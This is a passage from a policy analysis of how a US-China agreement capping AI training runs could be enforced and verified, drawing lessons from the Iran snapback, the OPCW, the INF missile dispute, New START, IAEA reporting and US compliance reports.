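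China and Russia could also obstruct the sanctions in practice. The snapback revived a sanctions committee, which works by consensus, and a panel of experts to assist it. In April 2026 the two countries opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the UN Secretariat's candidates for the panel, according to Security Council Report. In September the committee still had no chair, according to The National (2026), and the panel, which the two countries vetoed that month, had never had any members. The dispute also spread to unrelated work. By August the Council had gone eight months without agreeing who would lead its committees for the year, the longest such delay in its history, The National (2026) reports.

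An AI agreement could copy the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal, but that mechanism restored earlier Security Council sanctions, and there are none on the United States or China to restore. Their negotiators would have to write a penalty in advance, such as a ban on selling chipmaking equipment to the violator, and suspend it from the first day. Either government could then accuse the other, even falsely, and bring the penalty into force by vetoing any resolution to keep it suspended. Requiring the inspectorate to find a violation first would reduce the danger of punishment on a false accusation.

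Other countries would still have to apply the penalty. Russia and China gave up little when they refused, on legal grounds, to treat Iran as a sanctioned country. Most governments would lose a great deal of trade if they obeyed sanctions on China or the United States, so many would be tempted to find a similar legal argument.

### Naming the violator without the Council

After Russia closed the Syria investigation, other governments moved the work to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. On 27 June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71, and Russia and China voted against it. In April 2020 the OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, and a year later the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

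A similar vote in an AI organisation could produce a finding against the United States or China that neither could veto. Each would have many more supporters than Syria did, but would need more than a third of the votes to block a finding. This would not be possible under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, because its only decision-making body is a council on which both countries have a veto.

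Evidence would be a bigger obstacle. Syria refused to cooperate with the OPCW team, but the team still had witnesses, medical records and samples from towns that the government had not controlled at the time. A prohibited training run has no victims to interview, and all the physical evidence may be inside one guarded building. Outside Syria, the OPCW can help to identify an attacker only if the country where the attack took place asks for help, and in an AI case the country where the training run took place would usually be the accused.

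Suspending a great power's vote would not hurt it much. The United States lost its vote in UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2013 because it had stopped paying its dues, and it did not start paying what it owed until 2023.

### What the General Assembly can do

Since April 2022 the General Assembly, where all UN members have one vote and nobody has a veto, has had to meet within ten working days of every veto in the Council. It debated the veto of the Iran panel on 1 October 2026, the tenth working day, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). China used the debate to explain its vote, according to China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026). A veto now exposes a government to public criticism in the Assembly, but the debate did not restore the panel.

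The Assembly can also vote to condemn a country or recommend sanctions. Governments need not follow its recommendations, and great powers are used to losing such votes. Between 1992 and 2024, the Assembly called on the United States to end its embargo on Cuba every year but one. The 2024 vote was 187 to 2, and the embargo continued. A resolution against China might get far fewer votes, because many governments borrow from China or depend on trade with it.

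### Suspension and withdrawal

Under a bilateral agreement, the injured party can respond to a breach without anybody else's vote. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows it to suspend or end a bilateral treaty, wholly or in part, after a serious breach. China is a party to the convention. The United States is not, but it accepts most of the convention's rules as customary law. For lesser breaches, customary law allows countermeasures, in which the injured state withholds something it owes the violator, in proportion to the injury, until the violator complies again. The United States did this in 2023 when it stopped sending Russia data under New START.

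Members of a multilateral treaty keep some of these rights. Under the same convention, any member may suspend its own obligations if a serious breach by another "radically changes the position of every party". The United States and China could therefore join an international inspectorate and still respond to a violation themselves. The rule's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind.

Suppose an AI agreement capped training runs at 10²⁵ operations and China secretly trained a model with three times as many. The United States could announce that it would do one training run of the same size and then return to the limit. China would lose most of its advantage, and the agreement might survive.

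The threat to suspend the agreement deters cheating only if suspension would follow a violation quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gains 1 a year while both keep the limit, that a secret violator gains 3 a year instead, and that neither gains anything once the other side discovers the violation and suspends the agreement. Over five years, compliance is worth 5. Cheating is worth 3 if the other side responds after one year, but 6 if it takes two. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in July 2014 but did not give notice of withdrawal until February 2019, because it hoped Russia would give up the prohibited missile and it had allies to persuade. The withdrawal took six months, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Withdrawal freed the United States from a limit that only it was observing,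 but Russia kept its missile.

Matching a violation makes sense if the main danger is that one side falls behind, but not if the danger comes from the technology itself, as Scher and colleagues believe. An American training run would then add to the risk from the Chinese one, so the injured party would do better to retaliate in another field. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions and visa bans. Washington could also tighten its chip controls, and Beijing could restrict exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need. Those measures would hurt both economies, and either government might hesitate to use them over a violation it could not prove in public.

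Nobody outside a purely bilateral agreement can say whether a suspension is justified. A government that no longer wanted the limit could exaggerate a minor breach as an excuse to leave. A third country such as Brazil would share the risks from both sides' training runs but would have no obligation of its own worth suspending.

### Whether a finding is useful if nobody enforces it

International findings have rarely made great powers change their behaviour. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines in its waters. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and in October the United States vetoed the resolution, which had 11 votes in favour and 3 abstentions. The General Assembly supported Nicaragua by 94 votes to 3, but the United States never paid compensation.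 In July 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China had refused to take part in the case and called the ruling void.

Even a weaker country may largely ignore a finding against it. In 2023, the OPCW's team concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma about five months after the Syria investigation blamed the government for the Khan Shaykhun attack.

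The best argument for a public finding is that it could persuade other governments to act on their own. A few of them matter a great deal in AI because a Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. The Netherlands might be more willing to halt the servicing of chipmaking machines in China if an international staff had found a violation than if Washington had alleged one. China could object that this pressure would fall mainly on China. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan all rely on the United States for their security, so they would be much slower to cut off American companies after a finding against Washington. That gives Beijing a good reason to resist public findings, or to demand penalties that would affect both sides equally.

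A finding could also support the bilateral remedy. If inspectors confirmed the Chinese training run, other governments would have less reason to blame the United States for a matching one. If they cleared China, Washington would find it harder to use the accusation as an excuse to leave. The agreement could make a finding by the technical body sufficient grounds for a proportionate suspension, without referral to the Security Council. But in the example, cheating would still be worthwhile if inspectors took two years to reach a finding. The agreement might therefore let the accuser provisionally suspend its obligations after, say, 60 days and require it to resume them if inspectors cleared the accused, though the accuser could not undo a training run it had completed in the meantime.

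## What states outside the two powers can learn

If the United States suspended an AI agreement over a training run that China denied, countries such as Brazil and Indonesia would have to decide whom to believe. Even without such a dispute, they would want to know whether either power was secretly racing ahead and whether the two had agreed to overlook each other's violations. If the powers had asked other countries to limit their own training runs, those countries would also want to see the powers keep to the same limit. If the two powers were colluding, they would be unlikely to disclose it through a consultative commission in which they were the only members.

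### The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty is a good test of what outsiders learn from a bilateral agreement. European governments had a great deal at stake, but no European member of NATO was a party to the treaty (Kubiak 2018, *The INF Treaty*).

American intelligence noticed Russian activity that might violate the INF Treaty as early as 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised it with Moscow in 2013, and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. It told its NATO allies either in January 2014 or, according to SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*, in 2015. The public accusation appeared in an annual State Department report that did not describe the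 missile or give any evidence. Later editions added little. The 2017 and 2018 editions listed the kinds of information Washington had given Moscow, including the coordinates of the tests, but did not give the coordinates themselves.

Washington probably kept quiet to protect its sources. In November 2018 the American intelligence chief, Daniel Coats, finally explained how Russia had disguised the 9M729 missile, in remarks that his office published as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but it let a party test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test might have been legal by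 itself, so the American case depended on showing that both involved the same missile. The Diplomat (2018) suggests that this would have taken advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry. Coats said that Russia kept asking for more information to learn how the United States had caught it. Even so, few of the details he gave in 2018 look sensitive, and Washington could perhaps have published most of them in 2014.

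An AI developer could split up a violation in much the same way. Under a cap of 10²⁵ operations per training run, a company might declare three runs of 4 × 10²⁴ and start the second and third from the model that the previous run produced. The final model would have had 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations of training, but third states would see three legal runs in the declarations. To learn that the three runs were one, those states would have to examine the models or trust somebody who had.

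Some European governments at first found the American evidence unconvincing, and Kubiak says that Washington needed more than three years to persuade its allies. RFE/RL reported in December 2017 that they had been frustrated by how little technical evidence they received. That month NATO said only that a Russian missile system raised serious concerns. In July 2018 the allies said that, unless Russia gave a credible answer, a violation was the most plausible explanation. On 4 December their foreign ministers concluded that the 9M729 broke the treaty and strongly supported the American finding, according to the UK government's *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*.

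The intelligence that Washington shared in private, which German intelligence judged convincing, probably did most to persuade the allies. Russia also damaged its own case by denying that the missile existed until the United States published its Russian name in late 2017, and then saying that it existed but could not fly far enough to be illegal. In late November 2018 Dutch ministers, citing unspecified intelligence, told their parliament that the Netherlands could "independently confirm" the violation (The Moscow Times, 2018). Their statement was worth a good deal to other allies if the Dutch had their own evidence, but less if they had only reanalysed American evidence, and the public could not tell which was the case.

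Diplomacy also influenced the timing. Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018), a Reuters report, describes how allies led by Germany pressed Washington to give diplomacy one last chance and in return agreed to declare Russia in material breach. The allies made the declaration partly in exchange for a delay, so a government outside NATO could not have known how much the evidence had influenced it.

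On 21 December 2018, the UN General Assembly voted on a Russian resolution calling on Russia and the United States to preserve the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and comply with it. The resolution was rejected by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Rejects Resolution Calling for Strengthening Russian-United States Compliance*. The vote is a poor measure of what other governments thought of the evidence, because the resolution did not address whether Russia had cheated and the voting largely followed existing loyalties. TASS lists the European Union, Japan and Israel among the opponents, and China, Iran and Russia's military allies among the supporters.

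Malaysia's delegate explained that the country was "in no position to decide" whether the violation had occurred. Argentina and Peru thought the two parties should settle the matter between themselves. Switzerland abstained, though it said violations of parts of the treaty had become more evident. Iran claimed that all nations had a right and a duty to monitor such an important agreement, but the treaty gave them no way to do so.

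In January 2019 Russia invited foreign military attachés and journalists to see the missile's canister. Russian officers said a larger warhead and guidance system made the missile slightly longer than a permitted one but did not increase its range. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away, and the Americans argued that a stationary canister could not show how far the missile flew. They were right, but the attachés who attended had nothing to compare the exhibit with except American intelligence, which they had not seen. The treaty had no neutral staff to examine both.

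### What the host countries learned

Five European countries did have rights under a separate agreement. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom hosted American missiles, so Soviet inspectors needed to enter their territory. The five countries signed the agreement with Washington on 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty was signed. The text is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*.

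Under the agreement, the United States had to tell a host as soon as the Soviet Union announced an inspection there, and give it the inspectors' names. It had to identify the site at least an hour before the inspectors left for it. The host could object to an inspector who had a criminal record or whom it had once expelled. It could also nominate some of the escorts, help check the inspectors' equipment, and ask for an American briefing afterwards. The United States needed the hosts' consent to propose or accept any change to the inspection rules that directly affected them. Britain also exchanged notes with the Soviet Union, and the British government told Parliament that it regarded both documents as treaties, according to Hansard (1988).

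All these rights concerned American missiles on the hosts' soil. The Dutch government could learn what Soviet inspectors had done at a base in the Netherlands, but not what American inspectors had found in Russia. The agreement was also due to last only thirteen years, so it had expired long before the dispute over the 9M729.

A country that hosts a large American or Chinese data centre could bargain for similar rights, and perhaps for a copy of the inspection report. It would learn a good deal about that data centre, but very little about those inside the United States or China. A supplier such as the Netherlands might learn more from the service records of the chipmaking machines its companies have sold.

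### The totals published under New START

New START gave the public less detail but more regular information. Twice a year the State Department published the totals for both countries. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, the United States had 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,537. In September 2022 the figures were 1,420 and 1,549, against a limit of 1,550. Any government could see that the United States had made cuts and that Russia, which had started below the limit, had not needed to.

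The totals helped with the question of matched restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. Other countries could use the totals to follow one part of that bargain if they knew the counting rules. Each bomber counted as one warhead, for example, however many it could carry. Only the other party received the full declarations, with a figure for each base, although each government could publish its own data.

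Outsiders could not check the totals, but they had some reason to believe the Russian figures, because American inspectors visited Russian bases until 2020 and the United States published the figures without disputing them. That reassurance ended once Russia stopped supplying data. In May 2023 the United States published only its own total, 1,419.

The United States and China could each publish how many chips they had declared, how many large training runs they had carried out, and the size of the largest run. This would reveal few secrets. A country such as Brazil could use the figures to see whether the limit it had accepted was also constraining American and Chinese companies, but not to find undeclared chips.

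### What members of an inspectorate can see

A government that belongs to an international inspectorate is not thereby entitled to see the evidence. The IAEA's confidentiality rules bar other members from seeing its files on each state. The agency needs a Board decision and the consent of the states concerned to publish even a summary of information about a state's nuclear material. The Director General's confidential reports on a disputed country go to the Board and normally to the other members, and they often leak. The agency also publishes its overall conclusions once a year.

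A member of the International Atomic Energy Agency such as Indonesia could read why the agency suspected Iran, but could not test the swabs from Turquzabad or see the original tip. Indonesia still knew more than Malaysia did about the 9M729, the Russian missile that the United States said violated the INF Treaty, because it had an account from someone other than the accuser.

The agency's published conclusions also cover much less for some countries than for others. For a country without nuclear weapons that has accepted the Additional Protocol, the agency may conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the United States and China, the conclusion covers only the facilities they have volunteered. An AI agency with the same rules might report every year that selected American and Chinese data centres had complied with the agreement, but third states would still not know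 whether there was a secret project elsewhere.

| Arrangement | What other governments receive | What they do not receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INF Treaty | Notice and briefings, if they hosted inspected bases | Findings from inspections elsewhere |
| New START | Totals for both sides, twice a year | Inspection results and most Russian figures by base |
| IAEA | Reports on disputed cases, if they are members | Files on individual states, and tips |
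| Chemical Weapons Convention | The final report of a challenge inspection, if they are members | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons |
| Test-ban monitoring network | Raw data and analysis, if they have signed the treaty | Other governments' intelligence |
| 2025 draft agreement on AI | Whatever the two-member council decides to release | Most declarations, monitoring data and inspection results |

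Nobody has yet requested a challenge inspection, so no member has received a report under the chemical weapons rule, even though the rule looks generous. Of these arrangements, only the test-ban network routinely gives ordinary members the raw evidence.

### What third states and the UN have asked for

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first dialogue in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that by the time the evidence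 about a risk is clear, it may be too late for governments to act.

The UN's AI panel assesses existing research for every government. It could help a country with few specialists of its own, such as Indonesia, understand what the most advanced models can do. However, it has no inspectors, and a secret training run would not appear in the research it assesses. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, stresses that scientists need freedom from political influence, but governments need assessments that take account of political realities. An institution that gets the balance wrong, he says, loses its authority. This tension would be much greater for a technical body judging American and Chinese compliance.

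The UN scientific advisory board's 2025 brief, which does not represent the UN's official position, comes closer to verification. It suggests that an accepted technical method could provide a common, trusted source of information about AI. In one version, a developer would notify either its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would confirm the notification before granting access. The choice of recipient matters a great deal to third states, because if Chinese developers notified only Beijing and American ones only Washington, Brazil would learn nothing.

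Some of the most specific requests have come from outside government. At a high-level Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess the most advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Incident reports would help third states prepare for accidents, but they would reveal little about a government hiding a violation.

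China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and the organisation is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims do not include verifying compliance with agreements.

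The middle powers that joined may care more about other things than verification. Xi offered 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and Kazakhstan's president said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future. Gomes's Brazilian proposal for a multilateral agency is likewise mainly about safe access to open models. WAICO could in principle acquire inspectors later, but the United States is not among the founders named in these reports, and it would be unlikely to accept a judgment on its own conduct from an organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

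Chinese scholars have suggested other ways to involve third states. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, summarises several of their proposals from May 2026, none of which is official policy. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes extending the two countries' 2024 understanding on keeping nuclear weapons under human control to Britain, France and Russia, and taking it into the UN. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that AI governance must not become a closed club and must include developing countries. She also says that China would not accept a passive role in a compliance system that the United States alone had defined.

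Sun's route has the advantage of starting with something both powers have already accepted. But adding signatories would not give anyone more evidence. Pakistan could join a UN declaration on human control of nuclear weapons without learning how American or Chinese command systems work. To extend a bilateral agreement in a way that helps outsiders, governments would have to extend some of the reporting as well.

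### Whether the rivals' word would be enough

The best reason to accept a joint assurance from Washington and Beijing is that each would like to catch the other cheating. If American intelligence finds a secret Chinese project, the United States can embarrass China, justify its export controls and win over hesitant allies. A third state might therefore take a year without accusations as evidence that both are complying.

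How much a third state can learn from the two powers' silence depends on whether each would publish what it found. In the earlier example, suppose a third state starts the year thinking there is a 20% chance that each power is cheating, and neither power announces any cheating that year. If each always announced what it detected, the third state's estimate would fall to 4.8% for B and 14.9% for A. If each announced only half of what it detected, the figures would be 13.0% and 17.5%. If neither ever announced anything, they would stay at 20%. A has better intelligence, so its silence about B is more reassuring than B's silence about A, and outsiders would remain more suspicious of A.

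The 9M729 case shows the risk of treating a government's silence as evidence that its rival is complying. The United States suspected Russia for about six years before accusing it publicly, and a Swiss or Malaysian official reassured by American silence in 2012 would have been wrong. Part of the delay may have been due to uncertainty about what Russia was testing. But a government can also withhold an accusation because it has a summit coming up or wants something else from its rival, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies.

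Governments outside the talks already depend on what the two powers choose to disclose. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a commitment on military AI that the Chinese account did not mention. According to EconoTimes, China's foreign ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry described no safety mechanism. A third state could not be sure from these accounts what the leaders had agreed, let alone whether they would keep to it.

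Routine inspection by a technical body would help if the body published its conclusions. Suppose its inspectors had the same 60% chance of detecting cheating as in the earlier example and always announced what they detected, while each power still announced only half of what its own intelligence found. After a year with no announcement of cheating, the third state's suspicion of B would fall to 5.7% and its suspicion of A to 7.8%. These figures assume that any cheating happens at declared sites.

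Rivalry between the two powers does not protect third states when both want the same thing, such as letting their own companies exceed the limit. The IAEA's separate measurements protect Chile against a similar understanding between Argentina and Brazil. An AI verification body could do the same for third states only if it could publish a conclusion without US or Chinese consent.

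## Whether public compliance reports reassure third states

A government can publish its assessment of a rival's conduct without an inspectorate or the rival's permission. The United States has published such assessments since 1984, and Congress now requires them every year. If an AI agreement required both the United States and China to do the same, countries such as Brazil would at least have each side's view in writing.

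### How the American report works

On 23 January 1984, President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance, which Congress had requested in its latest arms control legislation. According to the fact sheet published by the Reagan Library (1984), the administration had already discussed all seven issues in the report with Moscow, in the Standing Consultative Commission and through diplomats, and the Soviet side had not met the administration's basic concerns.

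The administration worded its charges according to how sure it was. It said without qualification that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. It said that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty, that two missile programmes were "probable" violations of SALT II, and that some underground nuclear tests were a "likely" violation of a 150-kiloton limit. The fact sheet does not explain how "likely" differs from "probable".

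The present legal basis for the report is section 2593a of title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Annual report to Congress*. The President must submit the report by 15 April each year. The Secretary of State prepares it with the agreement of the head of U.S. intelligence, after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The U.S. Code (2015) also requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress a separate assessment in certain years. This gives Congress a second opinion, but the law does not guarantee one to third states such as Brazil.

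The State Department's arms control bureau writes the compliance report using facts from the intelligence agencies. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Testing and the Noncompliance Report*, describes exhaustive clearance by other offices and agencies, and treats the result as the position of the whole government. Clearance makes it harder for one office to insert a doubtful charge, but it takes time. According to Crail's *Compliance Report Delays Continue*, officials working on the 2005 edition spent a lot of time discussing what to include at each of three classification levels.

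Public compliance reports may omit findings that appear only in secret or top-secret annexes, so a third state cannot treat the absence of a charge as proof of compliance. *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered* (Gertz 1986), a *Washington Times* article, reported that the White House had publicly listed nine cases of Soviet cheating while a secret report of the same date listed a tenth.

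Today the State Department uses two main grades. A "violation" means the United States has determined that a country broke a legally binding obligation. A "compliance concern" means it has reason to suspect a breach, but the facts or the law remain uncertain. For purely political commitments, it uses the term "adherence" instead of "compliance". Neither grade includes a probability, so a concern could mean anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty.

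### The edition of April 2025

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers 2024. On biological weapons, it criticises Russia and North Korea most harshly. It accuses Russia of maintaining the offensive programme it inherited from the Soviet Union, which is a violation. It also finds that Russia failed to adhere to the Vienna Document, a political agreement under which European and other states exchange military data.

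China gets the lower grade. The State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production in Beijing and Lingbao. It lacks the information to tell whether China eliminated the programme, and it also has concerns about Chinese military research on toxins. On nuclear testing, the department identified no new issue for the public edition but remained concerned about both China and Russia.

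A third state could check a small part of this. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention file annual forms about their activities, and the State Department says China's forms have never mentioned the two production sites. Another member could confirm the omission by reading the forms, but they would not show whether anyone had made weapons in Lingbao.

The State Department found the United States in compliance with all its obligations. When other governments formally raised a legitimate concern, it reviewed the matter "to confirm" that American actions had complied, which does not sound like an open inquiry. The finding on New START also depends on treating Washington's withholding of data from Russia as a lawful countermeasure. That may be right, but the United States was judging its own conduct. Critics on the right also distrust the department's assessments. Spring and Dodge (2012),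 in *The Folly of the State Department's Assessment of U.S. Arms Control Compliance*, call the 2012 edition unobjective about both American and foreign conduct.

### Russian and Chinese replies

Moscow has tended to answer American compliance reports with charges of its own. In February 1984, a British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union had already responded to Reagan with a memorandum alleging American non-compliance (Hansard, 1984). When details of the 1985 report came out, the Soviet news agency Tass called it a new "anti-Soviet song and dance" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*). In 2020, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov denied that Russia had broken the moratorium on nuclear tests and suggested that the Americans might be putting their Nevada test site on high alert (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance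 Charges*).

Russia has also defended its suspension of New START. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), issued on the day the treaty expired, attributes the suspension partly to the parties' unsatisfactory implementation of some provisions. A third state reading both governments' statements would find that each considered its own refusal to supply data justified.

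China's closest equivalent is probably its November 2025 white paper on arms control, which mainly sets out China's own policies and does not assess other countries' compliance treaty by treaty. Chinese diplomats have given more specific replies, usually after an American accusation.

Public exchanges of accusations are of some use to third states because they show whether the accused government has an answer. But a complaint about Nevada does not show what happened at a Russian test site. Without a common format, a government can also ignore the charge it finds hardest to answer.

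### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had tried to hide its testing by using large underground cavities, which muffle the shock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test-ban treaty, which both countries have signed but not ratified.

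The State Department had expressed weaker concerns about Chinese testing since 2019. Yet its public report of April 2025 still did not mention the explosion that allegedly took place almost five years earlier. Third states could not tell whether American analysts had needed that long to be sure or officials had kept the evidence in a secret annex until they wanted to use it.

The United States at first gave only the date of the alleged Chinese nuclear test. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added that the event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of 2.75. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a seismic station in Kazakhstan detected it from about 720 kilometres away. Yeaw saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion.

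Others could check these details. The test-ban organisation's network had detected two very small events that day, twelve seconds apart. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, that both events were far below this, and that the data alone could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal from the region of the Lop Nur test site at 9:18. The wave pattern could fit an explosion, but earthquakes can produce similar patterns, and the two are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the signal. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

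In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) compared new signals with recordings of earlier events in the same area, a method that can reveal events too weak for routine processing. He had only a date for the possible nuclear test, taken from news reports that left the time zone unclear, so he searched three days of recordings. He found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, mostly in places with known activity and at hours that suggested mining. Only one was in the network's official bulletin, and it was too strong to be a hidden test. An analyst would still have to review the others by hand. The work shows that a specialist outside government can re-examine the evidence, but it neither identifies a nuclear test nor rules one out.

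Muffling makes it even harder to clear China. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which put the greatest recorded reduction in signal at a factor of 70, in salt, and expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. A hypothetical 300-ton test in rock would then look like one of 8 to 15 tons, so the network's failure to detect any larger explosion would not be evidence against such a test. Near an old test site, analysts can detect explosions below the general figure of 500 tons because they can compare signals with recordings of past tests, but the signal from a muffled test would still be faint.

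A third state with access to seismologists could confirm that the ground shook near Lop Nur at the stated minute, but it could not check whether a nuclear device was the cause or learn what other intelligence made Yeaw so confident. An on-site inspection might establish the cause, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

The public accusation also became part of a larger dispute over nuclear testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing on an equal basis with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before making his accusation. China's ambassador to the conference called the charge "completely unfounded" and a pretext for American tests, according to the Star Tribune. In March DiNanno told Congress that Chinese and Russian tests had given those countries a major advantage, and a State Department official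 disclosed that the United States was preparing to resume underground testing in response, according to The Washington Times (2026). Even if the accusation is true, its timing made it easy for China to dismiss it as a pretext. Private consultation might have left more room for an explanation, but third states would have learned nothing from it.

### What became of the 1984 findings

In principle, a government that publishes a false accusation will be less credible the next time, but only if somebody goes back and checks. Enough time has passed to check several of Reagan's charges.

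| Charge in January 1984 | How the administration put it | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An offensive biological weapons programme | As a fact | Boris Yeltsin confirmed it in 1992 |
| Involvement in toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | As a fact | Many scientists came to doubt it |
| A prohibited radar near Krasnoyarsk | "Almost certainly" a violation | The Soviet foreign minister admitted a violation |
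| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | A "likely" violation | A congressional research office found the tests consistent with the limit |

The administration's charges about the biological programme and the radar held up well. The toxin charge is the embarrassing one, because the administration made it without any of the doubt it admitted about the nuclear tests. Scientists found that the yellow spots witnesses had described in South-East Asia were largely bee droppings. The Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional office, reached its conclusion about the nuclear tests in 1988. On those tests, the administration had at least warned readers of its doubt by using the word "likely".

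Public accusations did not stop the Soviet Union from correcting its violation at the Krasnoyarsk radar. Ford (2020) recounts in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* that the United States refused to conclude new strategic weapons agreements until the Soviet Union did so. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then called the radar "a clear violation", and by 1991 the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle it. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations by then, so the public charge may have mattered less than the change of leader. But the written record made it harder for either government to pretend that the violation had been resolved.

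### Whether the findings follow politics

If politics determined the findings, their wording should soften when a president wanted good relations with the accused and harden when he did not. The findings on Russian biological weapons fit this pattern. In 2005 the State Department judged that Russia maintained an offensive programme. In 2010, when President Barack Obama was trying to improve relations with Moscow and win approval for New START, it reported no indication that Russian research had a prohibited purpose, and said only that it was unclear what had happened to the Soviet programme. By 2025 it again accused Russia of having an offensive programme, which it said had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one.

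If the 2025 account is correct, the 2010 account was misleadingly mild. New intelligence might explain the change, but the public cannot see that intelligence. Ford, the assistant secretary responsible for such matters in 2020, explains the general pattern differently, arguing that Moscow complied better when relations were good. The radar is evidence for this. But the same pattern would appear if Washington judged its rivals more harshly when relations were bad, and comparing editions cannot show which explanation is right. Ford also had an institutional reason to prefer the explanation that is kinder to Washington.

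Some findings have gone against what an administration might have wanted. In 2020 the State Department reported that Russia was complying with New START, even though the Trump administration had not decided whether to extend the treaty and a finding of cheating would have been a convenient reason to let it lapse. This is better evidence of independence than the similar 2010 finding about the earlier START treaty, which helped a president seeking votes for New START.

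Delays are easier to document. The State Department published compliance reports in 2003 and 2005, then none until 2010. The 2010 edition mainly covered 2004 to 2008, according to a later State Department report, so the public might have waited more than six years to read about an event in early 2004. Crail's sources attributed the delay to the bureau's small size, its work on Libya's disarmament, and the report's wider scope and additional highly classified material. One former official, however, thought that parts of the government were using the missing report to weaken the bureau. Republican senators had asked for the new edition before voting on New START, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*, and it appeared in July 2010.

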